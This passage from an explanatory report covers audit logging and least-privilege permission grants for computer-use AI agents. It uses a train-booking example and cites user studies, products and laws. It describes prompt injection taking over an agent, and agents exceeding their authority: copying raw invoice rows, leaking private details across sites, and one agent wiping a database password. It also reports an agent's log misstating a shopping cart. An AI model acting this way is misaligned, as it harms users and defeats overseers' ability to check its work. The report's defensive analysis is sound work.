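If someone changes the hotel payment to $150 to hide the overspending, the second fingerprint should be 76, but the log still has 69. If they replace the 69 as well, the third entry no longer matches. They could replace that too, so somebody else has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint. Anyone who compares the forged log's 49 with the copy's 28 can tell that the log has changed.

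A forger could cheat the toy formula by writing $143 instead of $240, which also gives 69, so the rest of the chain would still match. A good cryptographic function makes it practically impossible to find a false entry with the same fingerprint.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the program wrote it, or that the program recorded everything. If an agent runs a script, for example, the log may contain the command that started it but not what the script did.

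An accurate log of a computer-use agent's clicks is of little use without screenshots. An auditor can interpret "Click at 648, 108" only with a screenshot of what was under the pointer. A second screenshot, taken after the click, can show the result, but only as the page displayed it. To establish whether a hotel booking went through, for example, the auditor would still need the hotel's records.

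### What current products record

In its July guidance, Microsoft says a log should contain the agent's identity, its role and permissions, the resource, the action, the user the agent was acting for, the time, and an ID that connects the steps of a job across systems. Microsoft warns that logging only the model's replies produces an audit trail that "looks present but is useless for forensics".

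Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building business agents, records much of this. Its computer-use feature became generally available on May 26, 2026, according to Collab365. Microsoft's *Monitor computer use* explains that an administrator can replay a session as a series of screenshots, with the type, position and time of each action. The record also includes the instructions, the sites and apps the agent used, and the credentials it used there. This is good evidence of what was done and who did it. The instructions also help show what the agent was allowed to do, but Microsoft's list doesn't mention the permissions in force at each step. According to Microsoft's *Computer-using agents now deliver more secure UI automation*, organizations can also export the record or send audit logs to Purview, Microsoft's compliance service.

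Anthropic offers organizations a beta service that returns a transcript of each Cowork or Claude Code session. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, the transcript contains the prompts, replies and tool calls, with a verified user ID and timestamps. A separate activity feed, described in Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题*, keeps records of who did what and when for six years. It leaves out prompts and replies, so it may not show why something happened.

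The activity feed also contains nothing from before the organization turned on the service. Anthropic can export Cowork events to an organization's own monitoring system, but Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* says nothing is sent until an administrator sets up a destination. Organizations need to turn on the service and set up the export before an incident.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners who use agents at work, and 57.9% of them asked for persistent information or audit logs.

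### Can people find overreach in a log?

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 80 volunteers could spot overreach in an agent's requests. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to use the email tool and write to the auditor, so the request looks harmless unless the reviewer connects it to the earlier copying.

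Participants approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary approval prompt, and still approved 32.5% when they saw the user's original instructions and a full log in time order. A third display showed the same facts and added a sentence explaining their combined effect, for example that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. With that display, participants approved 24.2%, though the improvement over the log could be due to chance.

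These participants were approving actions in advance, and someone who already suspects a problem would probably look more closely. But the scenarios had at most 12 steps, while the coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied averaged about 65 actions, so finding one bad step in a real log may well be harder.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on checking the work of a computer-use agent called Magentic-UI. In the first, one participant believed an entry in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart, but the cart in the browser contained two. In another task, participants and the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts produced a wrong answer, even though participants could see the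 agent's steps and screenshots.

The researchers then designed an interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. The studies were small and examined agents' mistakes rather than actions beyond their authority, but they suggest that a clearer log can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate.

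Software can do some of the searching. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which data went into each file. In a test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When the evidence is incomplete, it reports the result as unknown instead of treating the action as safe. Such a monitor needs a precise grant of permissions to compare the agent's actions with.

### The privacy cost of recording a screen

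A recording of the hotel booking might also capture the user's card number, an email notification and a message from a friend. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log is a valuable target for attackers because it combines private data from many places. In Europe, a company that keeps such recordings needs a lawful basis under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and people who appear in them may ask for access to their data.

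Settings that seem to limit what is recorded may not apply to every record. Copilot Studio has a "Data without screenshots" option, but it applies only to the more detailed logs, and Microsoft says the agent's transcripts still include screenshots. Anthropic's export of Cowork events includes users' email addresses and the paths of connected folders whatever the content setting, and a folder's name alone can be revealing.

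Deleting logs sooner protects privacy but can destroy evidence. Copilot Studio keeps its detailed computer-use logs for seven days by default, but a user might not notice the hotel charge until the monthly card statement arrives. One compromise is to keep a plain list of actions for several months and screenshots only for risky steps, such as payments and permanent deletions. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar approach that keeps full records of high-risk actions and summaries of the rest. They also suggest encrypting sensitive fields and restricting who may read the log and for what purpose.

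### A representative's duty to account

Section 114 of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act requires a human representative to record all receipts, payments and transactions made for the principal, unless the power of attorney provides otherwise. The representative generally has to disclose this record only if a court orders it or if the principal, a guardian or certain others request it. The representative then has 30 days to produce it or explain in writing why they need up to 30 more. Article 1993 of the French Civil Code likewise requires representatives to account for what they have done.

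A representative's report of what they did is also a self-report, but a court can compare it with receipts and bank statements, and a representative who falsifies it can be held liable. Under American agency law, representatives must not mix the principal's property with their own, partly so that others can tell whose money paid for what. Giving an AI agent a separate user account similarly helps others tell which actions were the agent's and which were the user's.

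An agent's log has to cover more than a representative's accounts, because an agent may exceed its authority just by reading a private message. A representative's duty to keep accounts concerns money, property and transactions, so a nephew who manages his aunt's house doesn't have to list every letter he reads. The agent's log also has to be kept long enough for someone to request it. At Copilot Studio's default setting, it would be deleted before the 30 days allowed to a representative had passed.

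### Which rules require logs?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has the most direct rules. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. These duties don't apply yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, for uses such as recruitment and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

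Most everyday computer use will probably fall outside these rules, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its intended purpose. Surapani and colleagues note that even in a listed field such as recruitment, the Act exempts some systems that do only narrow procedural or preparatory work. An agent that copies applicants' names into a spreadsheet might qualify, but one that profiles the applicants could not. The Act also doesn't prescribe a method, so a provider could comply without hash chains or signed delegation records.

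Other official guidance is voluntary. The risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers auditing, and Singapore's framework for agentic AI calls for traceability. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) is more specific about what developers and deployers should keep for investigators.

Older laws can also require logs, whether or not AI is involved. Since 2005, US health-privacy rules have required most health-care providers to record activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. But Surapani and colleagues point out that such rules assume a single application and transaction, while an agent's task may run across several organizations. A hospital can also log every patient record opened but attribute the ones an agent opened to a physician.

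## How much authority does one everyday task need?

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a return train ticket to Boston for December 17 for at most $150, add the trip to the calendar, and forward the receipt to an employer's expenses address. The agent has to do six things:

| Act | Reads or writes | Reversible? | Affects other people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for trains | Reads | Nothing to undo | No |
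| Enter the passenger's details | Writes | No, the railway has them | No |
| Pay for the ticket | Writes | Only if the fare is refundable | Yes, the railway and the employer |
| Add the trip to the calendar | Writes | Yes | Only if others share the calendar |
| Find the receipt in the mailbox | Reads | No, the user can't take back what the agent has read | Possibly, if it opens other people's messages |
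| Forward the receipt | Writes | No | Yes, the expenses staff |

Apart from the search, only the calendar entry is easy to undo.

The agent doesn't need to read the rest of the calendar to add the trip, because the user has given the date. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a permission system that allows for this by separating permission to create an entry from permission to read or change existing ones.

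### Three ways to write the grant

To grant this authority as capabilities, the user's software would keep the card, calendar and mailbox to itself and give the agent five functions:

```
search_trains(to = Boston, date = Dec 17)
buy_ticket(seller = railway, max = $150, uses = 1)
add_event(date = Dec 17, uses = 1)
read_receipt(from = railway, after = purchase)
forward_receipt(to = expenses@employer.example, uses = 1)
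```

The agent can't pay another company or write to anyone else, because it has no function for doing so.

A structured token request could use the format that Lodderstedt and colleagues designed for OAuth. The field names here are invented:

```
[
  { "type": "ticket_purchase", "actions": ["buy"],
    "payee": "railway",
    "maxAmount": { "currency": "USD", "amount": "150.00" },
    "expires": "2026-12-07T18:00" },
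  { "type": "calendar", "actions": ["create"],
    "date": "2026-12-17",
    "expires": "2026-12-07T18:00" },
  { "type": "mail", "actions": ["read", "forward"],
    "from": "receipts@railway.example",
    "recipient": "expenses@employer.example",
    "expires": "2026-12-07T18:00" }
]
```

Different companies probably run the payment, calendar and mail services, so the agent's program would send each entry to a different server. A server must refuse a request that contains a field it doesn't recognize. If the user adds "refundable fares only" and the service has no such field, the request fails, so the user won't wrongly assume the service is enforcing that condition.

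The *Payment Mandate* in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already has suitable fields for the payment, with limits on the amount, the payee and the date. The maximum amount is in whole cents, so $150 is written as 15000, but one of the specification's own examples gives 100.50. Confusing dollars with cents could make a limit a hundred times too high or too low.

Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the user approves the limits on a screen that no language model controls, and the agent later signs for the actual fare. The company that supplies the payment credentials checks the fare against the limits. The protocol recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish, and it forbids the agent from reusing a grant unless the first purchase attempt failed. That last rule applies to the agent's own software, so a spending limit on the card is still useful in case the software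 fails to follow it.

The third version is a limited mandate, of the kind a person might give to a human representative:

> This agent may buy one return rail ticket to Boston in my name for December 17, 2026, for no more than $150 including fees. It may add the trip to my calendar and forward the receipt, but no other message, to expenses@employer.example. It may take minor steps that these acts require, but it must ask me before agreeing to anything that lasts beyond the trip. If it can't stay within these limits, it must ask me. This authority ends when the agent has sent the receipt, at 6 p.m. on December 7, or when I withdraw it, whichever comes first.

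| | Capabilities | Structured token request | Limited mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Particular functions, objects and numbers of uses | Anything the service has a field for | Anything, including purposes and when to ask |
| Who enforces it | The program that runs the agent | The service that receives the request | A human representative, and a court afterwards. With an agent, only the model, unless software adds checks |
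| What happens in an unforeseen case | The agent has no function for it | The service refuses, and the agent can request more authority | The representative interprets the purpose or asks |
| How it ends | The uses run out, or the program switches the functions off | The token expires, or the user revokes it | The representative finishes the job, the end date passes, or the principal revokes it |

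The law doesn't treat software as a representative, so an agent would receive the mandate only as an instruction. That instruction is still worth writing clearly. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested when models act and when they check with the user. Given explicit written rules, three models decided correctly 97.3% to 100% of the time. The cases were simple and nobody tried to mislead the models, so the result doesn't show that a hijacked agent would obey the mandate.

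The mandate handles surprises best of the three, but the other two are better at stopping an agent that ignores its instructions. A user could combine them by writing the mandate and having software enforce its amounts and names as limits. AC4A can draft such limits from a plain-language request, but the user should check them. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which leading models withheld access that a task needed and granted access that it didn't.

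Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A on a similar task, booking a flight with Outlook's calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent with permission to read the calendar for June could not read July or add an event in June. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user granted permission for that particular flight. When it tried to get the credit card details from the wallet, AC4A checked that request separately.

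AC4A also works with agents that use a browser. Before the agent sees a page, AC4A hides any protected part the agent has no permission to use, such as the button for saving an event. Somebody has to identify the protected parts of each page in advance, and everything else stays visible. If a redesign of the rail site added a new "Buy" button, AC4A might not hide it.

### The worst outcome in three set-ups

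To compare the possible damage, assume that a prompt injection takes complete control of the agent. The figures here are invented. In the first set-up, the agent uses the user's own browser profile, which has a saved card with $5,000 of available credit, a signed-in mailbox with 20,000 messages and an online drive with 3,000 files. In the second, the agent can't leave the browser and uses a separate profile, which is signed in only to the rail site and has a saved card with a $150 limit. In the third, the agent has no browser, only structured tools with the limits described above.

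| | Own profile | Separate profile | Structured tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at risk | $5,000 | $150 | $150, payable only to the railway |
| Messages the agent could read | 20,000 | 0 | 1 |
| Files the agent could read | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Messages it could send from the mailbox | Any number, to anyone | 0 | 1, to the expenses address |
| Work left for the user | None | The calendar entry and the receipt | None, once the tools exist |

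Most users could move to the separate profile today. Doing so reduces the money at risk by 97% and puts the mailbox and files out of reach. It still exposes the rail account, including past journeys and any bookings the agent could cancel. Structured tools reduce the risk only a little further, since an attacker could still waste the $150 on a useless ticket. Their main advantage is that they let the agent finish the whole task.

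The damage in the user's own profile could be greater, because the mailbox also receives password-reset links. An agent using that profile can also leak information without an attack. *AgentTell* (2026) examines agents that learn something private on one site and reveal it through their choices on another, even though the user has forbidden this and the task doesn't require it. For instance, an agent that has read about a hospital appointment in the user's mail might choose a special fare for hospital visitors when an ordinary fare would do.

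*Compromise Is Not Consequence* (2026) tested whether limits on a token hold when a model chooses the wrong action. Five open models, including Llama 3.1 and Mistral, chose actions outside their task, but no harmful action went through when tokens were restricted to the task. Tying the token to its holder or moving the check to a separate policy service didn't reduce harmful actions further. The limits on the train ticket should therefore provide most of the protection even in a simple system, but they wouldn't stop the agent from booking the wrong train to Boston.

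### What a narrow grant costs

Narrow limits cause trouble when something unexpected happens. Suppose the cheapest fare is $154, which is $4 over the user's limit. The agent should look for another suitable train and, if there isn't one, ask. The excess is trivial, but the user set the limit, and it would mean little if the agent could decide when to ignore it. AC4A has a setting called "YOLO" that grants whatever permission the agent lacks and lets it try again. Sharma and Grossman call this "not secure at all" apart from keeping a record.

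The agent should ask a question that the user can settle with a yes, such as "The fare is $154. Shall I buy it?" Pochampally replied to agents' questions with a fixed approval. The agents then went ahead after 97.5% of simple permission questions, but after only 65.0% of questions that offered an alternative and 33.3% of questions about timing. If the user says yes, the limit should rise to $154 for this purchase only. A user willing to pay $154 could avoid the question by setting the limit at $160 and asking for the cheapest fare.

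Suppose another company runs the return train, and its site prompts the agent to create an account. The agent should stop and hand over to the user. The account would outlast the trip, and opening it means choosing a password and accepting the company's terms. The user may prefer to check out as a guest or take a different train.

The receipt might also arrive as a link instead of an attachment. If the link leads to the rail site where the agent just bought the ticket, the agent should open it, because this is a minor step that the task requires. If the link would let the recipient change or cancel the booking, the agent should forward a copy of the receipt instead of the link. A link to any other site could be fake, so the agent should ask before opening it.

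A strict system like the one in *Beyond OAuth* may interrupt the user even when the link is genuine, because the agent can't look up the receipt before it has bought the ticket. People may be more flexible about such steps. In eight of the 12 Pochampally scenarios where the user had not asked for the proposed action, at least two of the three annotators would still have allowed it.

An agent may also fail to ask when it should. All ten models in Pochampally's study asked the user less often when carrying out tasks with tools than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked in 47.5% of its judgments but in 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. The two settings differed in several ways, so the study doesn't explain the drop. In their judgments, models were less willing to take an action they could not undo, but whether other people would see the result made almost no difference.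 The payment service should therefore reject a $154 charge whether or not the agent asks, and the mail service should reject any recipient except the expenses address.

The structured grant also takes up the user's time. If it takes five minutes to set up, and the questions about the fare and the account take a minute each, the user spends seven minutes on a ticket they might have booked by hand in the same time. For a single trip, the separate profile is probably better, even though the user has to add the calendar entry and forward the receipt. For a monthly trip, the user could reuse the grant with a new date and expiry, so the setup would average 25 seconds per trip over a year.

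Some limits are almost no trouble for the user. The expenses address is the same every month, so the user can put it on a fixed list. Noyan tried controlling external email with such a list instead of having a model predict which tasks needed it. The share of tasks in which the agent lacked a necessary permission fell from 21% to 18%, and the system's decisions to grant permissions became more accurate.

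### A rule for deciding how much to grant

A simple rule would be to allow the agent only the actions the task needs, and only until the task ends. If the user can't undo an action, the permission should also include an enforced limit, such as a maximum amount or a named recipient, that keeps the possible loss acceptable to the user.

By this rule, the calendar part of the grant is stricter than necessary. The user can easily delete a wrong entry, so the grant can allow the agent to create entries without specifying a date or number of uses. The payment, the forwarded message and access to the mailbox do need limits. Parkinson and colleagues point out that a disclosure can happen in seconds, so a short lease may not prevent it. They recommend forbidding actions whose misuse can't be undone, or requiring approval each time. The $150 limit can replace that approval for the ticket if the user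 is willing to risk losing that much.

Guidance from an international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 is somewhat stricter. It recommends that an agent have only the access its current task needs, that this access change as the task does, and that any increase require explicit authorization. By that standard, the date limit on the calendar entry should stay. Keeping it would do little harm here, but every extra limit takes time to write and may block something legitimate. The guidance also divides the work among developers, cloud providers and the organizations that deploy agents, but someone booking a ticket at home has no IT department and is more likely to follow a rule that takes a minute to apply.

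The same guidance supports relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. After several trips without problems, a user might reasonably stop confirming each purchase. They should keep the $150 limit, though, because a good record doesn't protect the agent from a new injection.

The *Least Privilege Manifesto*, by the head of Oso, a company that sells permissions software, complains that most agents outside coding are "so locked down they can't do anything useful". The separate profile gives this complaint some support, since it left two of the three jobs to the user.

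But Oso's solution, software that tracks which permissions each agent uses and removes the rest, is also a form of least privilege. That could work for a monthly trip, but a one-off task has no history to learn from. Oso also argues that short-lived credentials don't address the real risk, because an agent can do more damage in ten minutes than a person can in a year. This is a good reason not to rely on an expiry time alone, but the $150 limit still caps the loss however fast the agent works.

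Willison (2025) quotes the programmer Steve Yegge, who likes to give coding agents more and more freedom to see how productive they can be. Yegge had given one agent access to live systems on Google Cloud, though he had not given his agents access to a bank account. The agent wiped a database password and locked the network. Withholding permission to change passwords and network settings would probably have prevented this and still left the agent plenty of useful work.
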